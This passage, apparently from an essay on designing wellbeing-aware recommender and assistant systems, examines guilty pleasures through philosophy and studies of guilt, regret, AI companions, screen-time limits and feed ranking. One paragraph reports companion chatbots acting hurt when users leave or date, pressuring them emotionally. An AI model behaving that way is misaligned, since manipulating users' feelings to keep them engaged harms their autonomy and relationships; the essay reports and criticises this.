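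Guilt has no special authority on this account. Watson describes someone who feels guilty at the thought of moving away from his family, purely because of how he grew up, and someone who recoils from divorce although he sees no justification for staying married. Such feelings resemble values because people express them in moral terms, such as "divorce is wicked", and feel guilty when they go against them. But Watson says that a principle isn't one of a person's values if he wouldn't defend it on reflection. Goffin and Cova's surveys linked bad feelings about pleasures to both personal aspirations and social expectations, which suggests that guilty pleasures involve both guilt that reflects a person's values and guilt that doesn't.

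Values needn't favour the more austere option either. Watson points out that people value meals partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if they no longer got hungry and lived on tasteless capsules. Dana might likewise value an evening of silly television because she has a taste for it.

His test is harder to apply when a desire temporarily sways a person's judgement. At nine o'clock Dana may sincerely call the show worthwhile, though she thought otherwise at noon and will again tomorrow. Watson would give more weight to what she thinks before and after the craving. But guilt can temporarily sway judgement too. After a lecture from her mother, Dana may condemn a habit that she would defend a week later, so the planner can't assume that her disapproval always reflects calm judgement.

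In a 1987 paper, Watson also conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly do something because it is fun or thrilling, even though they don't judge it best. That fits many guilty pleasures. Dana could think the novel is the better choice and still fully support her decision to watch the show.

### When the disowned desire is the better guide

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing, like nearly everyone he knows, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but can't do it when he gets the chance, and feels he has done wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because, through his friendship with Jim, he has come to respond to him as a fellow human being. Jim's humanity is an excellent reason to help him, even though Huck doesn't recognise it as one.

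Huck's guilt matches his considered beliefs, so it doesn't count as a mere product of upbringing under Watson's test. Thinking calmly, Huck would say that people should return what belongs to others, and that Jim belongs to someone. He has absorbed the morality of a slaveholding society so thoroughly that it has become part of his own values.

Arpaly makes a similar point about a person's own good. She describes Emily, who is convinced she should complete a doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and unhappy in the programme. The work doesn't suit her talents, and the people who thrive there are very unlike her. Emily hasn't put these facts together into an argument, but her unhappiness is a response to them. If she quits on impulse, she may act more reasonably than if she follows her own best judgement. Similarly, Dana's craving on a weeknight might be a response to an exhausting job that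 her ideal of reading every evening doesn't account for.

A gay man whose church taught him to be ashamed of his desires may still feel the shame after he has stopped believing the teaching. Frankfurt could then say that the man has disowned the shame, and Watson could say that it doesn't reflect his values. But if he still believes the teaching, then on both accounts the shame would seem to represent him better than the desire does.

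Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a celibate who thinks there is something to be said for sex but more to be said for abstinence. Unlike the celibate, the first man sees no loss in going without sex. Watson suggests that even he would probably have to admit that sex would be pleasurable, but then doubts this because anxiety may spoil the pleasure. Watson adds that it isn't obvious that pleasure is good regardless of its object.

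A defender of the reflective verdict can answer that the man's verdict is defective because it rests on a false belief about where his desires come from. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and the person's own would support this. The answer seems right, but it requires someone to decide which of the man's beliefs are false, and a developer who does so is no longer just finding out what he values.

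Disowning a desire can also do damage. Peeters reports an objection from the philosopher David Velleman about Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks the man fell ill because he tried to cut himself off from his hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends to people with conflicting desires. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, and that people can identify with one desire without hiding the other from themselves. Dana can refuse to act on her craving while admitting that she has it. She can also learn from it, since Frankfurt accepts that even a disowned impulse may reveal something important about the rest of a person's mind.

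### When guilt tracks a moral reason

A man might enjoy bacon while believing that the pigs raised for it suffered badly. His guilt is about the pigs, so it should ease if he learns that they lived well, but not if he learns that none of his friends mind. Shame that depends on being found out should ease when he learns that his friends don't mind, however the pigs lived.

The origin of his concern doesn't settle whether it is sound. He may have picked it up from a vegetarian sister, much as Huck picked up his views from his neighbours. Both feel guilty because they keep acting against a moral belief they sincerely hold. But Huck's belief is false, whereas the bacon eater may well be right that it is wrong to pay for cruelty. A system that recorded only the strength and level of each desire could not tell the two cases apart.

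If a man feels guilty about eating bacon, talking him out of his guilt would not help the pigs. As with cruel entertainment, the moral concern belongs outside the wellbeing objective, but a meal planner could still respect it by suggesting another breakfast he likes or by telling him how a particular farm treats its animals.

### How outsiders pick out the true self

Huck's case and the gay man's may persuade readers partly because most readers today think slavery is wrong and gay relationships are not. Experimental philosophers have found that moral opinions like these influence what people take to be someone's "true self", the part of her that seems most deeply her own.

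Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, explains the finding with versions of a story about a woman called Sandra. In one, she craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers have usually said this is because she rejects it. In another, she is strongly averse to heroin but wishes she weren't, so that she could fit in with her friends, who all use it. People tend to regard the aversion as part of her true self even though she rejects it. Knobe concludes that people see whichever desire they think is good as part of her true self.

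In the third version, the two desires do not differ in value. Sandra is a student who feels drawn to one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but on reflection she always concludes that she should concentrate on another. According to Knobe, most people see the unreflective desire as closer to her true self. If people judged Dana the same way and thought dating shows were no worse than novels, they would tend to see her craving as closer to her true self.

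Knobe and the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested the role of observers' values more directly in experiments published in 2014. They gave liberals and conservatives descriptions of people who had changed in ways that only one political side would welcome. Participants were more likely to say that a person's true self had emerged when the change fitted their own values. They also tended to see good behaviour as coming from the true self, whether it arose from the person's beliefs or from feelings that went against those beliefs.

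These experiments concern how people judge others, so they can't establish what Sandra's true self is, or whether she has one. But they weaken an argument for second-order authority that relies on the example of addicts. The reader already thinks heroin is bad, and that may explain why the addict's wish to stop seems to come from his true self. Knobe speculates that philosophers came to trust reflection because the urges people reject in ordinary life are so often urges to do something bad.

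The experiments also limit what Huck's story can prove, since readers who approve of his kindness will tend to see it as the real Huck. Arpaly's argument doesn't depend on that impression. She claims that he responds to a good moral reason, which he can do whether or not his kindness is more truly his than his conscience is. For the same reason, a developer who thinks a user's guilt is mistaken hasn't shown that the guilt isn't the user's own.

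A developer who loves novels may therefore look at Dana's divided evening and conclude that she really wants to read. One check is to imagine the pleasures reversed, with a teenager who loves opera but whose friends mock it so much that she wishes she could stop liking it. If the developer would defer to Dana's disapproval of dating shows but not to the teenager's disapproval of opera, and knows of no other difference between the two cases, the developer is relying on a ranking of entertainment. The same check applies to people who rate an AI system's answers during training, since they may reward it for concluding that users deep down want what the raters admire.

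### Shame about AI companions

Many people now use AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and some feel bad about it. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users, half of whom used ChatGPT and half the companion app Replika, and interviewed 30 of them. About a third of the interviewees reported negative consequences, including shame. A 32-year-old Replika user said he wouldn't feel comfortable telling family and friends because they would think he was crazy.

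The paper traces the shame to stigma, which it suggests may be misplaced, since most interviewees turned to the chatbots in hard times, gained confidence and treated them as a supplement to human company. That is reasonable evidence that the habit can help. But one man had stopped looking for human dates, and the study recruited only people who were still using the chatbots heavily, so it would have missed anyone who had come to regret the habit and quit.

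The survey also found little shame towards the chatbots themselves. The average shame rating was 1.45 among Replika users and 0.91 among ChatGPT users, compared with 7.80 and 6.74 for gratitude. One explanation that fits the interviews is that people worried about what others would think but had no objection of their own.

Stigma doesn't explain every complaint, however. One woman began using ChatGPT for her studies, came to rely on it for everything and felt that she had become lazy and could no longer think for herself. She started monitoring her young son's use so that he would keep that ability. Her friends' approval would not resolve her worry, because she is worried about what the habit has done to her.

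Online discussions show a similar range. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 Reddit discussions of Character.AI, a service for role-playing with invented characters. In 552 of them, people felt or feared embarrassment about someone seeing their chats, and some used made-up names so that they could deny the chats were theirs. One user was failing at school after chatting in class instead of working. Another tried out he/him pronouns with the chatbots and realised that he was trans, so having a private place to experiment helped him find out who he wanted to be.

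Others feel that the habit takes them further from their ideals. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be. The paper links this remark both to the user's own values and to other people's judgement, which the user may have absorbed. One remark isn't enough to tell which mattered more, especially since the researchers paraphrased it to protect the user's privacy.

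Some of the guilt in these posts came from how the chatbots behaved. Users described companions that acted upset when they said they would be away. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, though they knew it wasn't real. If a system took that guilt as what the user really thought about dating, it would reinforce the chatbot's pressure on them not to date.

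Suppose four people each spend an hour with an AI companion. Throughout the hour, each person scores 7 for enjoyment and 4 for feeling bad about it. Each has a net affect of 3, but they need different things.

| What the person feels bad about | What a system could do |
|---|---|
| His friends would think he was crazy | Keep his chats private, and not urge him to cut down on their account |
| She keeps chatting when she means to revise for an exam | Offer to limit the chats until the exam is over |
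| Going on a date seems to hurt the chatbot | Stop the chatbot from acting hurt |
| She is turning into someone she doesn't want to be | Ask what she would like to change, and whether she would still want to if nobody else knew |

A single policy for all four would fail some of them. Reassuring everyone that companionship with a chatbot is normal might comfort the man with judgemental friends, but it would give the student an excuse to keep chatting. Telling everyone to use the chatbot less would help her revise, but it would confirm his fear that something is wrong with him.

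The woman in the last row could need either response. She may be repeating what her classmates say about people who talk to chatbots, or she may have noticed that she no longer calls her friends. The system may talk her out of an ideal she holds if it wrongly assumes stigma, or lead her to give up something that was doing her good if it wrongly assumes a considered ideal. Until she has said more, a limit she tries for a week would be easier to undo than a lecture about which of her feelings is really hers.

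## What guilt does to enjoyment, and how regret changes with time

Dana's guilt may change how much she enjoys the show, whether or not it reflects her own values. It could reduce her enjoyment, increase it, or come afterwards and leave it unchanged. Her 7 for enjoyment already includes any such effect, so her net affect is 3 in each case. But if guilt had been lowering her enjoyment by a point, her enjoyment would be 8 once she stopped feeling guilty, or 6 if guilt had been raising it by a point.

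### Spoiled pleasure

The best evidence that guilt spoils pleasure comes from people's reports of daily life. According to Chicago Booth's *Desire Dilemmas*, the psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and his colleagues used a method called experience sampling. They gave smartphones to 205 people in Würzburg, Germany, and asked them seven times a day for a week whether they had felt any desires in the previous half hour.

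Hofmann and two other colleagues later used the data to compare temptations (desires that conflicted with a person's own goals) with other desires. The desires ranged from sweets and television to sex, sport and sleep. Acting on a temptation brought a considerably smaller gain in happiness than acting on other desires, an effect the researchers called "spoiled pleasure". In the main analysis, the gain from giving in to temptation was not reliably above zero. The difference between the two kinds of desire was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for guilt, pride and regret.

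The evidence doesn't fully support the name. Participants rated how happy they were, not how much they enjoyed the cake or the programme. Someone can enjoy a programme fully and still be less happy than usual because she also feels guilty. The result therefore fits a hedonist's view, in which guilt is subtracted from pleasure, as well as it fits the idea that guilt reduces the enjoyment itself. A developer who uses happiness ratings to measure pleasure shouldn't subtract guilt from them, because the ratings probably reflect it already.

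People felt about as much regret after resisting a temptation as after giving in to one. On the study's scale, average regret was 0.96 after resisting and 0.87 after giving in, but only 0.17 after acting on a desire that didn't conflict with anything. If the planner withheld the show, Dana might feel less guilty but regret her evening just as much.

Guilt could still be useful if it helped people keep to their goals next time. FORRT's *How Guilt and Pride Shape Subsequent Self-Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, compares a German study by Hofmann and Fisher with a 2025 replication in Japan by Furukawa. Earlier guilt seemed to help indirectly, through how important people considered their goals, how much conflict they felt and how hard they tried to resist. But in the German study, guilt about a lapse also separately made people less likely to hold back later, an effect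 Furukawa did not find. The atlas records the replication as mixed. A developer has no good reason to preserve Dana's guilt in the hope that it will improve her self-control.

### Indulging when little is at stake

If conflict with a goal spoils a pleasure, people should do better by indulging when the conflict is weak. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Resistance* by combining four experience-sampling datasets, with 559 participants and 32,049 reports. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their general self-control, then reported during the studies how strongly each desire conflicted with a personal goal and whether they acted on it. The researchers estimated how much more each person indulged when the conflict was weak, which they called "strategic indulgence".

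People with more self-control reported weaker conflicts. They acted more on desires that involved no conflict (a coefficient of 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.39), but acted on conflicting desires about as much as other people did (−0.03, from −0.16 to 0.10). So they stood out for having less temptation to resist and for enjoying themselves when there was no conflict, rather than for resisting temptation.

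Weaker conflict and strategic indulgence were both linked to better mood. Weaker conflict accounted for more of the link between self-control and mood (an indirect effect of 0.06) than strategic indulgence did (0.02, with an interval that only just excluded zero). Across different moments in the same people's lives, acting on a desire was more closely linked to good mood when conflict was low (0.12) than when it was high (0.08). By that measure, the link was about a third weaker under high conflict.

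The evidence for strategic indulgence is weaker than the evidence about conflict. The researchers had already explored the idea in two of the datasets. In the other two, the link between strategic indulgence and self-control fell from 0.32 to 0.11 and was not significant, though these datasets contained far fewer reports. Where positive and negative mood could be separated, strategic indulgence was associated with less negative mood but not with more positive mood. One of those datasets measured negative mood only by guilt and regret. People who choose when to indulge may therefore avoid some bad feelings without enjoying themselves any more.

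These links also don't show causation, because the researchers measured conflict, indulgence and mood over the same period. They accept that a good mood may make people notice less conflict. Most participants were young women, and the findings may not apply to addiction or dieting.

With those reservations, the planner could try moving the show to a different night. If Dana feels guilty on Tuesday because she has a deadline on Wednesday, an episode on Friday might give her the same enjoyment with little guilt. Moving the show won't help if she disapproves of spending any evening on dating shows.

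Changing the amount may also help. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2016), in *Pleasure, Guilt and Regret in Consumption*, argue that excess, not pleasure, makes something a vice. They reviewed papers on self-control in nine journals and found that over 70% divided options into vices and virtues. A typical experiment offers chocolate cake or fruit salad and counts each choice of cake as a failure of self-control. Yet they point out that millions of Italians eat pizza several times a week and stay slim. If Dana's guilt is about the fourth episode, the planner can stop after three and leave the novel for another night.

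### Whether guilt can sharpen pleasure

Goldsmith, Cho and Dhar (2012), in *When guilt begets pleasure*, reported the opposite effect. Dhar became interested in the subject after watching a colleague eat a chocolate bar and describe feeling both pleasure and guilt (Walsh, 2015, *Can Guilt Make You Happy?*). In the first experiment, participants believed they were tasting a chocolate for a market test (Deccan Herald, 2012, *Guilt can enhance pleasure*). The researchers primed some of them beforehand by bringing guilt to mind, and those participants enjoyed the chocolate more.

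The researchers' explanation is that people learn to connect guilt with pleasure, partly from experience and partly from advertisements, films and songs about guilty pleasures. In time the connection may become automatic. Pacific Standard's *Guilt Makes the Pie Taste Sweeter* reports their warning that a health campaign that makes smokers feel guilty might make the next cigarette more enjoyable.

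There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. In the closest study, a master's thesis titled *Guilt, the Most Intriguing Ingredient*, Oberstadt (2015) gave chocolate to 145 people at Leiden University after they had read advertising slogans. Those who read slogans containing the word "guilt" or "guilty" rated its tastiness at 5.57 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for those who read neutral slogans. Slogans that only hinted at guilt, such as "Devil's delight", made no difference to the taste rating (5.02), although people who read them were willing to pay the most for a bar. If guilt itself made chocolate more appealing, taste ratings and the price people were willing to pay should rise together.

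Elder and Mohr (2020), in *Guilty displeasures*, found that guilt reduced enjoyment among people who were trying to restrict what they ate. When the researchers evoked guilt, these participants held back from savouring, whether they were imagining a treat or eating real food.

These results can all be true, because being reminded of guilt is different from feeling guilty about what one is doing. Someone with no objection to chocolate may take a word like "guilty" on the wrapper as a sign that it will be rich and good. A dieter has a goal that the chocolate threatens, so she has a reason to feel guilty about eating it. Dana is more like the dieter, because she has a volition against watching the show. A menu labelled "guilty pleasures" could spoil her evening, though it might add to the fun for a viewer who uses the phrase as a joke.

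### Before, just after and hours later

The planner also has to decide when to ask about guilt. Kotabe, Righetti and Hofmann (2019), in *How Anticipated Emotions Guide Self-Control Judgments*, asked people to predict how strong their feelings would be and how long they would last. People expected pleasure to fade fairly quickly and guilt to last longer, and they gave guilt a lot of weight when judging whether to resist a temptation.

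Such predictions may exaggerate how bad people feel straight afterwards. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, asked diners at a restaurant in Ithaca, New York, about regret over dessert. Servers handed out the questionnaire with the menu on some days and with the bill on others. The researchers then ran two similar studies with smokers. The table gives average regret on a scale from 1 to 7, with the figures for smokers being estimates for those with a strong intention to quit.

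| Group | Expected beforehand | Just afterwards | More than an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners on a diet | 4.32 | 2.50 | Not measured |
| Other diners | 2.25 | 1.79 | Not measured |
| Smokers on a university campus | 5.07 | 3.08 | Not measured |
| Smokers recruited online | 5.05 | 4.15 | 5.03 |

Part of the drop in regret at the restaurant may have occurred because people who expected to regret dessert skipped it, and only diners who had eaten it could rate their regret afterwards. The smoking studies avoid this problem because everyone in them smoked. In all three studies, the gap was largest among people with a goal to protect. Smokers with little intention to quit reported similarly low regret at every point.

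Chun and colleagues suggest that people defend themselves against regret. Before dessert, a diner who expects regret can decline it, but afterwards she can only feel bad or find an excuse. This fits research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, which people often relieve by changing those beliefs. Togans and McConnell (2026) cite a meta-analysis of 113 publications in which guilt was the strongest predictor of the size of dissonance effects. But the experiments on dessert and smoking did not measure excuses directly, so the explanation is still a plausible guess.

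If it is right, a rating button at the end of an episode records Dana's answer when she is least likely to admit regret. A hedonist would accept her report of little regret as a measure of how she feels at that moment, since regret she has explained away doesn't hurt, but would keep measuring into the night. Someone who wants her reflective verdict has reason to ignore the rating, because Dana may be making excuses.

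Her forecast may also be wrong. If the 4 she gave for guilt was a prediction, and the guilt she felt averaged 2.5, her net affect from the show would be 4.5 instead of 3, which is higher than the novel's.

### Regret at having resisted

Over the years, people's regret seems to fade for pleasures they took and grow for pleasures they refused. *Repenting Hyperopia*, by Keinan and Kivetz, uses the medical word for long-sightedness to mean being too prudent for one's own good. The researchers asked 63 airport travellers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person to recall choosing work or choosing pleasure, either the previous week or at least five years ago. Participants then rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

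| Present feeling | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Guilt at choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Regret at choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Missing out after choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |

For choices made last week, people regretted choosing work over pleasure about as much as the reverse. For old choices, they regretted choosing work far more. But each group had only about 16 people, and participants picked their own examples, so the older ones may have been more serious, such as missing a friend's wedding five years ago rather than a drink last week.

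In another of their studies, everyone considered the same kind of event. A week after the winter break, 69 students thought about either that break or the previous year's. They rated statements such as "I should have travelled more" and "I should have studied more" from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted the average for studying, working and saving from the average for fun, travel and spending. The result was −0.5 for the recent break and 0.7 for the earlier one, so students regretted too little work and saving more after the recent break, and too little fun and spending more after the earlier one. At a reunion, 24 alumni looking back 40 years regretted their caution more than the students regretted theirs over the recent break.

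Other psychologists had found that people at first regret things they did, and later regret things they failed to do. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* records a replication by Yeung and Feldman that supported this pattern in three studies, with weaker effects than the original, but did not find it in another. The pattern also can't easily explain the winter-break results. Keinan and Kivetz (2008) point out in *Remedying Hyperopia* that regret at not studying should then grow as well, since not studying is also a failure to act. But the students regretted not studying less for the earlier break.

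The finding concerns everyday dilemmas in which it isn't clear which choice is better. The researchers do not claim that people should always give in, and they expect compulsive buyers and lifelong smokers to keep regretting what they did.

It may not help the dating show much, either. In a further study, people explained a regret about a choice between work and a holiday. When the choice had been made 20 years earlier, 53% mentioned things like life and memories, compared with 10% when it had been made the day before. Few people will treasure the memory of watching an ordinary episode. Dana may one day wish she had accepted more invitations, and the show could be one reason she stayed at home.

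The same shift appeared, however, with a choice as minor as dessert. The researchers told 124 students about one person who had chosen chocolate cake and another who had chosen fruit salad. When the choice was a day old, the students rated the cake eater's present guilt at 3.8 out of 7. When it was five years old, they rated it at 1.8 and thought the salad eater would feel more regret than the cake eater. These are guesses about strangers, so they are better evidence of what people believe about regret than of what people feel.

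### Which later verdict to trust

A rule that the planner should choose whatever Dana will later be glad of would have to specify how much later. She may play down her regret as the credits roll, feel it again the next day, and five years on care more about the fun she missed. None of these studies followed the same people through all those stages, so the sequence is pieced together from different people and different temptations. Still, it is enough to show that which option she is glad of can depend on when she looks back.

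Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode in which a provider would ask users about regret days or weeks after a decision. Guilt may still be fresh then, while the sense of having missed out has had little time to grow. An assistant trained on those answers could learn to recommend more self-denial than its users will be glad of in ten years.

A developer might then prefer Dana's latest judgment, because the older Dana knows how things turned out and can see the whole pattern of her evenings. Keinan and Kivetz think this wider view is why regret changes over time. Turning down one holiday seems harmless because there will be others, and a person notices only later that she turned them all down.

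But the older Dana also judges from a comfortable position. A graduate who wishes she had partied through the winter break already has her degree, perhaps because she studied. She no longer fears the exam, so she may give too little weight to the harm partying would have done to her studies. Guilt can also fade because people forget, even if they haven't changed their minds. A man may feel less guilty about bacon he ate five years ago than about bacon he ate this morning, even though the pigs suffered as much in both cases.

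A hedonist counts every hour of feeling, so no single verdict settles the matter. Suppose Dana could go away with friends for a weekend or stay at home and work. If she went, she would feel guilt at an intensity of 4 for two hours, a total of 8 points. If she stayed, she would feel mild regret at an intensity of 1 for ten minutes a month over the next five years, which comes to ten hours, or 10 points. The regret would therefore outweigh the guilt, even without counting the fun of the weekend.

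Asking people to consider regret in the distant future can change what they choose. In one of Keinan and Kivetz's experiments, 122 students entered a lottery and chose between a $30 drugstore voucher and a year's subscription to an entertainment magazine as their prize. Of those who first considered which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% picked the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered how they would feel the next day. The figure was 38% when the question gave no date and 40% when there was no question about regret, which suggests that people usually think of the near future unless prompted to look further ahead.

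*Let Your Older Self Decide*, a diploma thesis from Vienna (Kastner, 2014), repeated the experiment online with a concert voucher in place of the magazine. People who thought ten years ahead chose the concert more often than those who were not asked about regret, but did not differ significantly from those who thought one day ahead. Kastner analysed only 81 people after excluding 64 others, so the study gives little information about the size of the effect.

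In the restaurant study, a question about regret may have had the opposite effect and discouraged diners from having dessert. About 39% of those who answered it before the meal said they weren't planning to have dessert, while 26% of those who answered afterwards had gone without. Diners may not have followed their plans, but a planner that asks Dana "Will you regret this?" at nine o'clock may be nudging her towards the novel, and one that adds "in ten years" may be nudging her towards the show. If the planner needs her opinion, it could ask whether she would regret her choice tomorrow and whether she would regret it in ten years, and tell her that people often answer the two questions differently.

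## Whether people do better when systems serve their ideals

Dana's verdict on an evening can change with time, so asking her to forecast it may not tell the planner enough. A developer could instead run an experiment, giving some people what they are drawn to and others what they say they would ideally want, then comparing how they fare. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They distinguish a person's actual preferences, meaning what she is drawn to, from her ideal preferences. Their example is a reader who would ideally want even-handed political reporting but is drawn to sensational opinion pieces.

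### Articles matched to wants or to ideals

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. People rated how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later, how much they actually wanted to read it, and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models to predict how much someone would actually and ideally want to read ten of the articles, given their plans to read or save the other 42. The predictions were rough. The article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random picks.

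For the main experiment, the researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 6,488 new people, who rated the same 42 articles. They randomly assigned each person to receive the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one from the ten. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The two tailored recommendations were often the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. In this group, people matched on their ideals more often received personal finance tips, while those matched on their actual preferences more often received a story about a paternity scandal.

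Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, so that the later ratings would not come only from people who had wanted it. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| Measure | Matched to actual preferences | Matched to ideals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
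| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Which recommendation did people more good depends on the measure. A hedonist would judge by enjoyment, where the articles matched to actual preferences scored half a point higher. Someone who trusts people's reflective verdicts would judge by whether they felt better off, where the articles matched to ideals scored 0.71 higher. Someone who defers to choice would note that 60% of the people offered their supposedly ideal article preferred a random one. The paper's title equates feeling better off with being better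 off, which a hedonist disputes.

People who say they are "better off" may also just be restating their ideals. A reader who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may say that the tips made her better off because she approves of reading such things. The gap was already 0.69 before anyone read the article, and reading it barely changed that. People may have predicted the benefit correctly, but the numbers would look the same if they had simply given their opinion of the article twice.

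A hedonist would also want to know about guilt, which the researchers did not ask about. If the scandal left readers feeling guilty, its overall effect on how they felt could have been worse than that of the finance tips, as with Dana and the show.

The readers also gave up less than Dana would. In the training data, where the two recommendations differed, the article matched to people's ideals scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on how much they ideally wanted to read it, and about 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. Dana would give up something she wants at 7 out of 10 for a novel she wants at 4. The experiment therefore gives developers little evidence about options that people admire but hardly want.

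People's ideals also differed little from one another. In the training data, the article with the highest average ideal rating scored 65 out of 100, and the personalised picks scored 68. For actual preferences, personalising raised the score from 52 to 59. The researchers might therefore have achieved much of the benefit for people's ideals by sending everyone the same top-rated article. People may agree about what is worth reading, or they may give the answer they think a sensible person would give.

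Finally, each person received only one short article and said what they would pay, but didn't have to pay it. Someone who is glad to get one page of finance tips might still tire of them within days. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but other researchers have studied what happens when people restrain themselves for weeks, and what feeds look like when they follow people's stated wishes.

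### Limits that people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports the screen-time experiment that Brown cites. In 2020, around 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their everyday use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for about three months. The researchers randomly offered some of them a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Separately, they offered some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

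In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that 89% of those offered the limits set some, although nobody paid them to, and 78%, the figure Brown cites, were still using theirs near the end. Social media use in the group offered the limits fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, and use was still 12 minutes a day lower six weeks after they stopped.

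So people wanted the limits, and the limits worked, but the effect on wellbeing was much smaller. The payments raised an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither the payments nor the limits significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

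A hedonist would see little gain in these results. Someone who gives priority to what people endorse on reflection could reply that the participants spent their time more as they wished, which was the point of the limits. The wellbeing surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use, so they could have missed benefits that build up slowly.

Each minute people gave up through limits they chose helped them about as much as each minute they gave up for money. If living by one's own ideals were good for people in itself, one might expect the minutes given up through limits to help more. But the estimate for the limits is too imprecise to rule out a difference, and many of the people who took the money probably wanted to cut down anyway.

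Allcott and colleagues also built an economic model that attributes 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. They value the resulting loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. The model treats the plans people make in advance as the standard, so it assumes that Dana is right at noon and mistaken at nine o'clock. An economist who trusted her judgement at nine could count the same minutes as a benefit. The researchers add that people can use social media more than they would like and still gain a lot from it overall.

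People vary widely around these averages. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. A planner that cut everyone's screen time to serve their ideals would impose an ideal that many of them don't hold.

Some people in the experiment could override their limits at once, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes or could not override them at all. That comparison is directly relevant to the 40-minute delay Dana might ask for, but Allcott and colleagues have left its results for a later paper. They also warn that a tool hidden in a settings menu would probably have less effect, because their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their goals.

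### Feeds built from what people say they want

Limits control how much people see but not what they see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how content is selected in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking by predicted engagement would have shown each person first, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants read all of them in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

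Overall, people valued the tweets Twitter picked very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued its political picks less than the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's ranking was therefore a passable guide to which tweets people wanted, except for political tweets, where it was a poor one. Its picks made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

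The researchers then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. These tweets left readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's picks did. Giving people what they said they wanted seems to have improved their feelings in this study, whereas Khambatta and colleagues found that matching people's ideals reduced their enjoyment.

The different questions may explain this. Dana could truthfully say she wants to see more dating shows and still wish she didn't want to, so her answer would express a want, not an ideal. The link with feelings is also partly to be expected, because someone who had just enjoyed a tweet was likely to ask for more like it. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, which was calculated from tweets people had already read, half of them supplied by Twitter's own ranking.

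The re-ranked feed also had a political drawback, because it reduced hostility mainly by showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed at about the same level. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they could reduce hostility without narrowing the range of views.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares the news young Americans say they want (their stated preferences) with the news their behaviour suggests they want (their revealed preferences). Participants had a minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. On average, they reacted to unreliable sources about as much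 as to reliable ones, but gave the reliable ones significantly more coins.

The researchers recorded a gap if someone reacted to a low-quality post but gave that kind of post one coin or none. This is a lenient test, because ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a single coin is hardly a rejection. Only four of the 38 people who reached that stage showed no gap, and the researchers did not interview them.

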